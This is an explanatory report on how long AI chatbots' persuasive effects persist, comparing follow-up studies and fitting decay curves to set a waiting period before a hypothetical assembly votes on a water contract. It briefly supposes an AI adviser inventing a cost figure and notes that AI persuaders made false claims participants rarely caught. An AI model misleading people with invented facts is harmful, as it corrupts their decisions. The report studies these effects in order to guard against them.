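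The other experiments in the article produced larger immediate effects. In Canada, the chatbots moved voting intentions by 8 to 10 points. Conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs moved support by more than 10 points, according to the commentary. Of these, the ballot measure is closest to the water contract, because it was a single policy question that people had probably thought little about. But Lin and colleagues describe a follow-up only for the U.S. presidential experiment.

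### Five to ten months later

Many of the researchers behind the British study later compared AI with skilled human persuaders and followed the results for much longer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026. In the first three, 4,055 people rated British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed them by text with a partner who argued for them, and rated them again. The partner was either a person or one of six AI models, and participants did not learn which.

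The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey-takers to champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the best of them could win up to £1,000. For comparison, some conversations were with an AI about a neutral topic. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it immediately after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

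In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back and asked the same questions. About 69% of the participants in these three experiments (2,782 people) answered, typically ten months after the conversation in the first two experiments and five months after it in the third.

AI's effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points later (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), which the researchers report as 14% retention. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's advantage over humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5.

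Dividing both ends of the interval by 12.9 gives a retention of roughly 3% to 26%. So for opinions like these, a designer can rule out that half of the influence typically lasts that long, but can't rule out that a quarter does. The same calculation for human persuaders gives a range from below zero to 26%. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so the experiment does not show that people keep a larger share of an opinion change when it came from an AI rather than a human.

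The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they analyzed it with the statistical models they had preregistered for the immediate effects. People returned at similar rates after talking to an AI and after talking to a human, and AI's lead over humans remained after corrections for dropout. These results make uneven dropout a less likely explanation for the lead, but it could still distort the 1.9-point estimate, which comes from a comparison with neutral conversations.

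Many people also took part more than once. The 4,055 participants held 16,088 conversations, about four each, and could be given the same issue again in a later experiment. If people who first had a neutral conversation later heard an AI argue for the proposal, the groups would differ less at the follow-up, and AI's effect would seem to have faded more than it did.

Politeness toward the researchers right after the conversation could have a similar result. The team argues that politeness can hardly explain an effect that lasts for months. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't show how much of the other 11 points was sincere.

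Nobody surveyed these participants between the conversation and the fifth month, so the experiment can't show when the loss happened. In the earlier British study, which used the same survey platform and the same kind of policy questions, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking by the same proportion every month, about one ten-thousandth of it would have remained after ten months, far too little to detect. The 1.9 points that did remain suggest that opinions move back quickly at first and slowly afterward. The two studies used different models and instructions, so together they show only the rough shape of the decline.

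### A second request for money

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured real donations. Its 2,888 participants talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional canvasser from a British fundraising firm, or, as a control, with an AI about a neutral topic. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. On average, people who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

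About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and let them choose again. They detected no effect of either conversation. Claude's lead over the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so as much as a third of the original lead may have remained.

This does not show that donors had changed their minds about the charity, because the second gift was a new decision and someone who has given once may feel they have done their part. Still, the first decision came minutes after the conversation, when the influence was strongest, and the charity keeps that money whether or not the influence lasts. A mandatory wait of months between the appeal and the gift might have removed most of Claude's effect, but the experiment does not show what a delay of a day or a week would have done.

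### Feelings about the other party

Gains in warmth toward political opponents faded faster than changes in opinion about policy. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 1,104 American Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes. One group talked about environmental policy with a bot that played a typical Republican, and a control group debated cats and dogs. All participants then rated their warmth toward Republicans from 0 to 100.

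Right after the chat, people who had talked with the Republican bot were 9.75 points warmer than the control group. A week later, 924 participants (84%) gave another rating, and the difference was 1.03 points (interval −0.41 to 2.47). About 11% of the initial difference remained, or about 25% at the upper end of the interval.

Many of the later ratings clustered at the bottom of the scale, which makes the average a poor summary, so the researchers also ranked participants by warmth and compared the ranks. On that measure, about 21% of the effect remained, which was still statistically significant. By either method, roughly four fifths or more of the effect had disappeared within seven days. The two groups dropped out at similar rates, so uneven dropout probably doesn't explain the decline.

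Lira Luttges and colleagues had expected substantial fading because earlier experiments had found it after brief conversations between human opponents. In another of their experiments, a chat of this kind corrected some of the Democrats' mistaken beliefs about what Republicans think. The one-week follow-ups measured only warmth, so they don't show whether the corrected beliefs outlasted the warm feeling or disappeared with it.

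*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) measured feelings and beliefs in the same people. The researchers asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to write down their position on a political issue. A chatbot then posed as a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with that position. The researchers expected surprising conversations, in which an opponent agreed or an ally disagreed, to reduce polarization most.

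At first, people whose opponent agreed with them showed a 5.3-point smaller gap between their warmth toward their own party and toward the other than people whose ally agreed with them. They also thought the other party stood 11.3 points closer to them on the issue. At least four weeks later, 1,627 people (82%) answered a second survey. The researchers presented it as an unrelated study, so people were less likely to repeat earlier answers to seem consistent. By then neither effect was statistically significant, although some of the effects may have persisted undetected.

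Only one effect lasted. When an ally had disagreed with them, people placed their party 5.4 points further from their own position right after the conversation and 3.9 points further in the second survey. So 73% of the effect remained, with a range from about 36% to 109%. The result was still statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but singling out the one effect that lasted tends to exaggerate how much of it remained.

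In the same experiment, changes in people's beliefs about the other party's position also faded, so fading is not limited to feelings. The conversations barely changed participants' own positions on the issue, so they are weak evidence about a vote on a contract, where the concern is that the adviser has changed the members' own views.

### No detectable fading after two weeks

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* first gave 400 participants a questionnaire on intellectual humility, meaning how readily they accept that their beliefs may be wrong. One group then had a guided conversation in which an AI explained intellectual humility, asked probing questions and had them invent situations in which it helps. A control group had an unrelated conversation of the same length. The guided conversation raised scores by 0.187 on a 7-point scale. Fourteen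 days later, when about 346 people answered again, the difference was still 0.187, and the researchers reported a retention ratio of 1.02.

The match is imprecise. The interval for the change between the two surveys runs from a loss of 0.091 to a gain of 0.092, about half of the effect in either direction, so retention could be anywhere from about 51% to 149%. The effect is also small, at about 3% of the scale's range. People rated their own humility after a lesson on what humility is and why it is useful. Their scores may have risen partly because they had learned which answers sound humble, which they could easily remember for two weeks.

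In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe an effect that grew over time. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. Each participant then had eight chatbot conversations. In four, the chatbot tried to change the participant's judgment of an act, and in the other four it kept to neutral subjects. When trying to persuade, it argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. After about two weeks, 47 participants rated the acts again.

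Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues found larger standardized effects at the follow-up and say the influence strengthened. But the two later ratings did not differ significantly, and ratings after the neutral conversations also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Subtracting this decline gives an effect of 0.47 points both times, which removes the apparent growth.

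Only 26 of the returning participants had also rated some acts below 5. For them, the same subtraction gives an effect of 1.25 points toward strictness at first and 1.52 points later. With so few people, the increase could easily be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The neutral conversations cannot reveal this drift because they cover acts with both high and low first ratings, so the upward and downward drifts cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. In a more convincing test, the chatbot would have argued for even harsher judgments of acts that people already considered very wrong.

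The same conversations also changed how severely participants wanted to punish the offenders, an opinion closely related to their moral judgments. This overall effect was gone after two weeks, whether or not the change in moral judgments lasted.

### The results side by side

An asterisk in the table marks a later effect that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

| Study | Topic | Sample | Interval | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention |
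|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policy issues | People who talked to GPT-4o and answered twice, from a study of 29,560 | 1 month | About 10 points | About 4 points | 36% and 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | 2,306 at the start | About 1 month | 2 to 3 points | About 1 point | About a third |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | British policy issues, AI persuaders | 2,782 at follow-up, all persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
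| Same | British policy issues, human persuaders | Same follow-up | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points* | 5% |
| Same | Donations, AI's lead over canvassers | 2,888 at the start | About 4.5 months | 14.7 pence | 1.4 pence* | 10% |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Democrats' warmth toward Republicans | 924 of 1,104 | 1 week | 9.75 points | 1.03 points* | 11%, or 21% by rank |
| Kim and colleagues | Gap in warmth between the parties, after an opponent agreed | 1,627 of 1,983 | At least 4 weeks | 5.3 points | Not significant* | Unclear |
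| Same | Perceived distance from own party, after an ally disagreed | Same follow-up | At least 4 weeks | 5.4 points | 3.9 points | 73% |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | About 346 of 400 | 14 days | 0.19 on a 7-point scale | 0.19 | About 100% |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments, toward leniency | 47 of 53 | About 2 weeks | 0.47 on a 9-point scale | 0.47 | About 100% |
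| Same | Moral judgments, toward strictness | 26 | About 2 weeks | 1.25 on a 9-point scale | 1.52 | About 120% |

The percentages in the last column cannot be used to rank the subjects because they were measured after different lengths of time. The change in warmth toward Republicans faded far faster than the change in policy opinions, with 11% remaining after one week, compared with 14% after most of a year. For the same reason, the humility result after two weeks does not conflict with the British policy results, since nobody knows how much of the change in humility would remain after ten months.

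The comparison groups also differ. Most of these experiments compare the conversation with a chat about something unrelated. Lin and colleagues compare people who heard opposing cases with each other. Kim and colleagues compare surprising conversations with a friendly one between political allies, which may have had its own effect that wore off.

Estimates of retention are less precise when the immediate effect is small. An error of half a point in the later survey changes estimated retention by 20 percentage points if the immediate effect was 2.5 points, but by only 4 if it was 12.9 points. The estimate that American voters retained "about a third" of the effect is therefore much less precise than the sample size suggests.

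The conversations also had different purposes, since the models in the policy experiments were told to persuade, while the bot that played a Republican only had to answer as a typical member of that party. Donating also costs participants money, unlike moving a slider on a survey.

### What a designer may assume

More than half of an AI's influence on a policy opinion will probably fade within a month. If the adviser moved average support for the water contract by 12 points, 4 to 5 points would remain after the thirty-day wait, based on the British figures. About 1.7 points would remain after ten months, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.1, but few decisions can wait that long.

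If the assembly is almost evenly divided, a shared push of 4 or 5 points could still decide the vote.

Unlike the members, the participants in these experiments took a paid survey and had nothing to decide afterward, so many probably gave the issue little further thought. Members who know they must vote will keep reading and talking about the contract, which could reinforce the adviser's arguments or expose their weaknesses. They can also go back to the adviser during the wait, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

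A retention figure for policy opinions should not be applied to other kinds of belief. A member might still believe the adviser's claim that bills will fall, as people kept their corrected beliefs about conspiracy theories, but become less enthusiastic about a private operator. None of the experiments in the table tracked both beliefs about a policy's effects and support for it. If a decision depends mainly on a factual claim or a moral judgment, it is safer to assume that an empty wait of a few weeks removes none of the influence.

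## Why some changes of mind fade and others stay

The assembly will set the length of its wait before anyone has run a follow-up survey on the water contract. It therefore has to guess how long the adviser's influence will last from what is visible on the first day, such as how the adviser argued and how much the members cared. A theory from psychology helps with this guess, and decades of research on human persuaders offer a comparison for AI.

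### Thinking about the arguments or going by cues

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published the *elaboration likelihood model* of persuasion in 1986. Elaboration is their term for thinking about the content of a message, for example by comparing it with what one already knows. People do this when they have the time and some knowledge of the subject, and when they want to, usually because the outcome matters to them. An assembly member who does this asks whether the operator's cost figures make sense, and her attitude depends on what she thinks of them. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route.

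A member who is tired or indifferent takes the peripheral route, relying on cues that take little effort to judge, such as the adviser's apparent expertise or the number of its arguments. In later versions of the elaboration likelihood model, people can use these cues and weigh the merits of the arguments at the same time.

The model predicts that a change of mind lasts longer if the person reached it by thinking about the arguments. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) explains that effortful thought connects new ideas more firmly to a person's other ideas, so they come to mind for longer. A member who worked out what the contract would mean for her own street may think of it again whenever a pipe bursts there, while one who merely found the adviser impressive has little to remind him of it.

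Changes of mind may also last longer when people expect to have to give a judgment. People who expect this keep a running tally as they hear each argument, and the tally can survive after they forget the arguments. People who are asked without warning form an opinion from whatever they remember. Assembly members know they will vote, so their changes of mind might last longer than those of survey participants.

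The evidence is mixed. Hill and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which people read all of a fictitious candidate's positions in one sitting and later judged him by the full set, including positions they could no longer recall. When another researcher spread a similar task over several weeks, the newest position dominated people's judgments.

### How good the evidence is

In most laboratory studies of the 1960s and 1970s, opinion change faded within days or weeks, according to Hill and colleagues. Researchers tried to make it last by repeating the message, having people write out their reactions, and using a "gruff and stern" voice. These methods often worked, but few resemble ordinary persuasion.

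A later experiment on attitudes to urban growth fits the model better. Strong arguments changed people's opinions, but most of the change had faded 21 days later. It lasted in a small group with the highest scores for "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how inclined people are to think hard. But researchers cannot randomly assign need for cognition, and people who score high on it probably differ in other ways, such as how much they already know. Hill and colleagues also note that a 1995 review of the evidence, which Petty co-wrote, covered few studies, some of which had validity problems.

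The model also makes circular reasoning easy, because one can always explain a lasting effect by saying that people must have thought hard about the message. A designer needs signs they can check beforehand, such as whether the decision affects the members personally and whether they had time to question the adviser.

Careful thought can still lead to a wrong conclusion. If the adviser invents a cost figure and a member bases her whole view of the contract on it, the thought she puts in may make the error last longer. On this theory, a waiting period in which nothing else happens removes the influence of a charming manner sooner than that of a plausible false fact.

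### Campaign ads fade within days

The effects of political advertising can disappear quickly. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign. They randomly assigned when his television ads started in different media markets and how often they ran, and interviewed about 1,000 voters a day.

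Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the television ads aired, but a week later the effect was practically nothing (−0.17 points), according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials. The main ad showed landscapes and everyday Texans while Perry said he was proud of the state, so it gave viewers little to think through.

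Hill and colleagues matched advertising records with surveys from the 2000 presidential election and found that the ads lost half their effect in about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the ads had larger immediate effects but lost half of them in only one to two days. A large immediate effect therefore does not show that the effect will last.

Some of the effect of the presidential ads lasted at least six weeks. Hill and colleagues attribute this to a minority of viewers who thought about the ads while watching them. The advertising was not randomized, so other campaign events could have influenced their estimates, but the Texas experiment points to the same rapid decline.

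### Doorstep conversations can last for months

In *deep canvassing*, a longer kind of doorstep conversation, the canvasser asks voters to explain their views and reason from their own experience. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested it in South Florida and found that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

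The 56 canvassers told voters they might have to vote on a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They asked each voter to remember a time they were judged for being different and to compare it with what transgender people experience. At the end, voters said whether and how the exercise had changed their minds. A control group talked about recycling.

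Broockman and Kalla then surveyed the 501 voters who had come to the door, presenting the surveys as part of a broad opinion study. Warmth toward transgender people was about 10 points higher in the treatment group, which was more accepting in every survey from three days to three months after the visit.

The survey after six weeks also included an attack ad against such laws. On a scale from −3 to +3, support for the law was 0.36 points higher in the treatment group before the ad and 0.40 points higher right after it. The ad lowered support in both groups. By the three-month survey its effect had worn off, but the effect of the conversation had lasted, and the treatment group was still 0.30 points ahead.

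This comparison is the most useful one for a designer, but it has two weaknesses. The three-month difference in support for the law is significant only by a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. The conversation also differed from the ad in many ways besides how much thought it required, including its length and the presence of another person. Broockman and Kalla say they cannot be certain that active thinking made the effect last.

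Conversations with AI are two-way, like deep canvassing, and about as long, but most of their effect on policy opinions fades within a month. A two-way conversation is evidently not enough to make a change of mind last.

### When an influence grows: the sleeper effect

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) traces the idea of a sleeper effect to research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Carl Hovland and his colleagues surveyed soldiers either five days or nine weeks after an army propaganda film was shown. The difference between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks.

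Hovland and Weiss (1951) then gave people messages from trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. Over time, the messages from trustworthy sources lost some of their effect, while those from untrustworthy sources kept theirs or gained slightly. Many participants could still name the untrustworthy source, so Hovland and Weiss concluded that people stop connecting the source with the message, rather than forgetting the source as Hovland had earlier supposed. For example, a member might still know that the operator paid for the AI adviser, but no longer think of it when remembering the adviser's cost figures.

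Later researchers disagreed about whether the effect was real. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets and measured how persuasion changed between an immediate and a later survey, in standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary):

| What people received | Average change over time |
|---|---|
| A message with a reason to trust it, such as a credible source | −0.21 |
| A message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 |
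| No message | +0.08 |

Agreement rose just as much among people who had received no message, so on average the distrusted messages kept their effect but did not gain influence. Trusted messages lost part of their effect.

Real growth, of about 0.25, appeared only when people were given the reason for distrust after the message and were able and motivated to think about what they heard. People warned beforehand may ignore the message or judge its arguments on their merits, but people warned afterwards have already absorbed the arguments, so the warning only holds back the arguments' effect. One explanation, which Pratkanis and colleagues proposed in 1988, is that the warning then loses its force faster than the arguments do. In the 11 data sets that recorded whether people remembered the warning, growth was greater where fewer did.

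The evidence for these conditions is narrow. Only ten of the 72 data sets combined a late warning with a topic that mattered to the participants, and seven of those ten came from a single 1978 report. In all ten, participants also saw the message more than once and knew a good deal about the topic, so it is hard to tell which of these conditions matters. Most participants across all 72 data sets were university students.

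Because of the sleeper effect, a disclosure made during a waiting period can wear off before the vote. Suppose an auditor reveals on the second day that the operator supplied the adviser's data, and the members stop trusting the advice. By day thirty, the disclosure may no longer affect them much, while the arguments still seem sound. The wait would then have increased the adviser's influence. The city could guard against this by repeating the disclosure just before the vote. In one 1953 experiment in the collection, persuasion fell by 0.21 when researchers reminded people of the untrustworthy source just before the later survey, and rose by 0.11 when they did not. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, but the difference is in the expected direction.

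Simply labeling the adviser as an AI would probably not produce a sleeper effect, which can occur only if the label weakens the message at first. In *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, all 955 participants talked to an AI, but researchers told some that it was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. The debunking conversations worked about equally well in both groups.

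Albarracín (2017) considers the classic account of the sleeper effect incomplete. The reverse can also happen: people notice that a respected source gave weak arguments, but later remember only that the source was respected. A member who noticed the adviser's weak reasoning on the first day might remember a month later only that an expert system had recommended signing.

There is one hint of delayed growth after conversations with AI. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had Americans argue for or against their own political views in two sessions 14 days apart, mostly with a chatbot. Among those who argued against their own view with the chatbot, self-reported perspective-taking did not improve significantly in either session but rose slightly between them. This analysis was exploratory, and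 the comparison group, which wrote essays without AI, had only ten people. The classic explanation for delayed growth, that people forget their reason for distrust, doesn't apply here because the participants had no such reason.

### What makes a debunking conversation work

*Just the facts* tests whether AI debunking depends on the arguments or on how the AI delivers them. The researchers assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4. The AI still lowered conspiracy beliefs when participants knew that it aimed to change their minds, when they had to debate it, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

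The researchers also compared the AI's persuasive tactics and found that only appeals to reasoning helped explain how much people's beliefs changed. Most participants who felt persuaded credited the AI's use of evidence. This looks like what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and it fits the finding that conspiracy beliefs, once corrected, changed little over two months. But the experiment explains why belief falls, and it could stay down for different reasons.

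Facts alone can't explain persistence, because conversations about policy also rely on them. In the experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information, and most of its effect still disappeared within months. There are at least three possible reasons why conspiracy beliefs stay corrected for longer:

- A conspiracy theory is a claim of fact, and a person who has seen good evidence against it may consider the question closed. An opinion on immigration combines many considerations, and different ones may come to mind a month later.
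- People keep hearing arguments about immigration from both sides, whereas someone who has given up a conspiracy theory may rarely hear it defended again.
- In the debunking experiments, participants chose a theory they believed and the AI answered their own reasons for believing it. In the policy experiments, the researchers assigned the topic, and some participants may not have cared about it.

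No experiment described so far has varied one of these while holding the others constant. Differences in how the researchers measured retention may also explain part of the gap.

### The puzzle of long, fast messages

In those policy experiments, the AI wrote 294 words per reply on average and responded in under a second. Elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under the limit and about 37 without it.

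Someone who receives that much material that quickly may have little chance to look for flaws, and may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Participants were also poor at spotting errors, as their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. This suggests the peripheral route, so AI's influence should have faded faster than that of human persuaders. Yet AI kept at least as large a share of its effect, 14% compared with 5% for humans.

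These figures are too imprecise to count strongly against the theory, since their ranges overlap almost entirely. Both kinds of persuader also lost most of their effect, as the theory predicts if most participants gave the arguments little thought.

If the retention rates really are similar, the simplest explanation is that AI and humans persuaded people in the same way. AI would then have produced more of the same kind of change, and there would be no reason for it to fade at a different rate. This fits with the finding that the number of claims also predicted how persuasive the human partners were.

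Alternatively, speed may restrict thinking less than it seems to. Participants could read an instant reply at their own pace, taking up to four minutes before the conversation timed out. Having more claims also makes it more likely that one will suit a particular reader, who might need to remember only that one. A sharper test would compare retention after full-speed and slowed-down AI conversations, since these differed mainly in length and pace. Until then, designers shouldn't shorten a waiting period on the assumption that quick persuasion wears off quickly.

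### Signs to look for on the first day

| What the designer can see | What to expect | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| A short, one-way message with little argument, such as a campaign ad | Most of the effect is gone within days | Well supported |
| A warning that comes only after people have absorbed strong arguments | The effect can grow as the warning loses its force | Well supported for written messages, though under narrow conditions; conjectural for AI |
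| Listeners with the time, knowledge and motivation to think | Slower fading | Conjectural for AI; a small number of laboratory studies support it |
| A conversation that asks people to reason from their own experience | The effect can last for months | Conjectural as a general rule; it did last in Florida, but the reason is unclear |
| A change in a specific factual belief rather than an overall opinion | Slower fading | Conjectural; it rests on comparisons between different studies |
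| Listeners who know that they will have to decide | Slower fading | Conjectural |
| Long, fast messages from an AI | No known difference | Conjectural in either direction |

The assembly members know they will vote, the contract affects their own water bills, and the adviser gives them evidence. For each of these reasons, their changes of mind will probably fade more slowly than those of people taking a paid survey. The earlier estimate that 4 to 5 points would remain after thirty days is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, unless the members hear good counter-arguments in the meantime.

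## Calculating how long a wait would have to be

By the British estimate, a thirty-day wait would still leave 4 or 5 points of the adviser's influence on the water vote. To calculate how long the wait should be, a designer needs to know how far the influence must fall before it no longer decides the vote, and how many days that takes. The designer then has to weigh a wait of that length against the drawbacks of delaying the vote.

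### How much influence the vote can tolerate

Suppose the assembly approves the contract if its members' agreement with signing averages above 50 on a 0 to 100 scale. (A real assembly counts votes, but the average is easier to start with.) Without the adviser, the average would be 46 and the contract would fail. The adviser adds 12.9 points, which was the immediate effect of the AI persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, so the average on day zero is 58.9.

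The contract stops passing once no more than 4 of the 12.9 points remain. Call the retention at which this happens R*:

R* = (50 − 46) / 12.9 ≈ 31%

If the average without the adviser were 49 instead, only one point of the adviser's influence could remain, and R* would be 1/12.9, or about 8%. The more evenly the assembly is divided to begin with, the more of that influence has to disappear.

This step assumes that large and small effects fade at the same rate. Coppock tested this in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (2017), using 60 comparisons from 18 survey experiments on political opinions. He found that the size of the immediate effect was essentially unrelated to the share that remained about ten days later. The assumption is so far reasonable, though larger effects faded faster among the campaign ads that Hill and colleagues studied.

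### Three curves

Researchers usually measure retention once or twice, so a designer needs a curve to estimate it on other days. In each formula below, t is the number of days since the conversation.

The *exponential* curve is R = exp(−kt). The influence loses the same proportion of what is left every day, set by k, until almost none remains. This would happen if every member who was still persuaded had the same chance of reverting each day, however long they had held the new view.

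The *exponential with a floor* is R = p + (1 − p) exp(−t/s). The floor p is the share of the effect that does not fade over the period considered. The rest fades exponentially, with about 37% of it left after s days. A curve like this would appear if some members had thought the arguments through and others had not. Coppock suggests it could also appear because people give a new argument too much weight while it is fresh, then later give it a normal weight but still remember it.

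The *power law* is R = (1 + t)^(−b). The influence fades quickly at first and then more and more slowly, without reaching a floor. This can happen when people forget at different speeds, because the quick forgetters revert early and the people who are still persuaded are increasingly the slow ones. If people's individual forgetting rates k follow a skewed distribution called a gamma distribution, the average of everyone's exponential curves is exactly this power law.

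One measurement is enough to fix the exponential and the power law. Hackenburg and colleagues found retention of 36% and 42% after a month, so take 39% at 30 days. The curve with a floor needs a second number, and the 14% that remained in the British follow-up after five to ten months can serve as p. Solving for the unknowns gives:

- k = −ln(0.39) / 30 = 0.0314 per day
- s = 30 / ln(0.86 / 0.25) = 24.3 days
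- b = −ln(0.39) / ln(31) = 0.274

| Days after the conversation | Exponential | Exponential with a floor | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 83% |
| 10 | 73% | 71% | 52% |
| 30 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 60 | 15% | 21% | 32% |
| 90 | 6% | 16% | 29% |
| 300 | 0.008% | 14% | 21% |

All three curves pass through the same point on day 30, but by day 90 the power law leaves almost five times as much influence as the exponential.

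### The required waits

To find the required wait, set R equal to R* and solve for t:

- Exponential: t = −ln(R*) / k
- Exponential with a floor: t = s × ln((1 − p) / (R* − p)), or never if R* is no higher than p
- Power law: t = R*^(−1/b) − 1

| Average without the adviser | R* | Exponential | Exponential with a floor | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 31% | 37 days | 39 days | 71 days |
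| 49 | 8% | 81 days | Never | 31 years |

When the average without the adviser is 46, the first two curves give nearly the same wait, because 31% is not far below the 39% that all three share. When that average is 49, the choice of curve determines whether any wait is long enough. A designer who knew only the exponential would set a wait of about twelve weeks, but if the curve with a floor is right, 1.8 points of influence never fade, the average settles at 50.8, and the contract passes however long the assembly waits.

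These waits only bring the average down to 50, which is a tie. If the average would have been 46 without the adviser and the city wants it to fall to 49, the waits grow to 46, 54 and 203 days. The extra point nearly triples the wait under the power law because the influence is hardly fading by then.

The power law gives the shortest wait whenever R* is above 39%, because it falls fastest in the first days. This could matter for an assembly, whose members may be harder to persuade than people taking a survey. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) gave opinion articles to online workers and to people they call elites, such as lawmakers, journalists and policy professionals. According to *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, the articles shifted opinion by an average of 0.52 standard deviations among the online workers and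 0.28 among the elites. If the adviser likewise moved the members only half as far, by about 6.5 points, R* would be 62%. The waits would then be 15 days, 14 days and, for the power law, 5 days.

### Which curve fits the evidence

The plain exponential badly underestimates the effect that remains over long periods. Fitted to the 39% remaining at one month, it predicts about 0.001 points after ten months, whereas the researchers measured 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3). Some participants answered the follow-up after only five months, but even then the exponential predicts 0.12 points, which is below the interval.

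Fitting the exponential to the later measurement, 14% at ten months, doesn't help, because it then implies 82% retention at one month, about twice what Hackenburg and colleagues found. It would also lengthen the first required wait from 37 days to 179. The curve with a floor matches both measurements, but only because it has a second adjustable number. The power law was fitted to the one-month figure alone and predicts 21% at ten months, which is within the interval. The existing measurements are not enough to tell whether the curve with a floor or the power law is right.

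Hill and colleagues had the same problem with campaign ads. When they fitted several curves to the same data from the 2000 presidential election, the estimated half-life was 11 days with the exponential and 2 days with the power law. They repeat a warning from memory research that results can "depend in dramatic ways on the function used". Curves with a steep start and a long tail fitted the presidential data slightly better, but the exponential fitted better for the 2006 races, where almost none of the ads' effect lasted beyond five days.

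The clearest evidence for a floor comes from the opinion articles. Coppock and his co-authors surveyed the online workers immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days. Coppock reports that about 52% of the effect remained at the second survey and 50% at the third. An exponential curve through the 10-day figure predicts 14% at 30 days, and a power law predicts 39%. Both predictions are well outside the margin of error of about 5 points around the measured 50%. Nearly all of the fading happened in the first ten days.

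If AI advice followed that pattern, retention would stay above 31% and no empty wait would be long enough, even for the assembly that starts at 46. The one-month AI results are below 50%, so the floor for AI conversations is probably lower too. But nobody has surveyed the same people several times in the weeks after an AI conversation about policy, so the shape of the curve is unknown.

### How uncertain the answer is

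The calibration combines two studies that used different models, instructions and issues. Part of the drop from 39% to 14% may therefore be due to differences between the conversations rather than time.

Each figure is also uncertain. Replacing 39% with 36% or 42% puts the first required wait at 34 to 40 days under the exponential and 36 to 43 days with a floor. The range is much wider under the power law, from 50 to 102 days.

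The interval for the later follow-up, roughly 3% to 26% retained, matters most when the vote is close:

| Floor | Wait if the average would have been 46 | Wait if it would have been 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 38 days | 91 days |
| 14% | 39 days | Never |
| 26% | 46 days | Never |

For an assembly that starts at 46, the floor hardly changes the required wait, and six or seven weeks is enough across the whole range of floors if this type of curve is right. For an assembly that starts at 49, the data are consistent with a required wait of three months, a longer one, or no wait being long enough. The true floor could also be lower than the retention measured after several months, since the effect may still have been fading then.

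For some kinds of influence, the formula gives no finite wait. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* found a retention ratio of 1.02 after 14 days, which makes k slightly negative, so the fitted curve rises. But the uncertainty around that ratio also allows retention of about 51%, and an exponential curve through that point falls to 31% after 24 days. A designer with only this experiment to go on could not choose between a 24-day wait and no wait.

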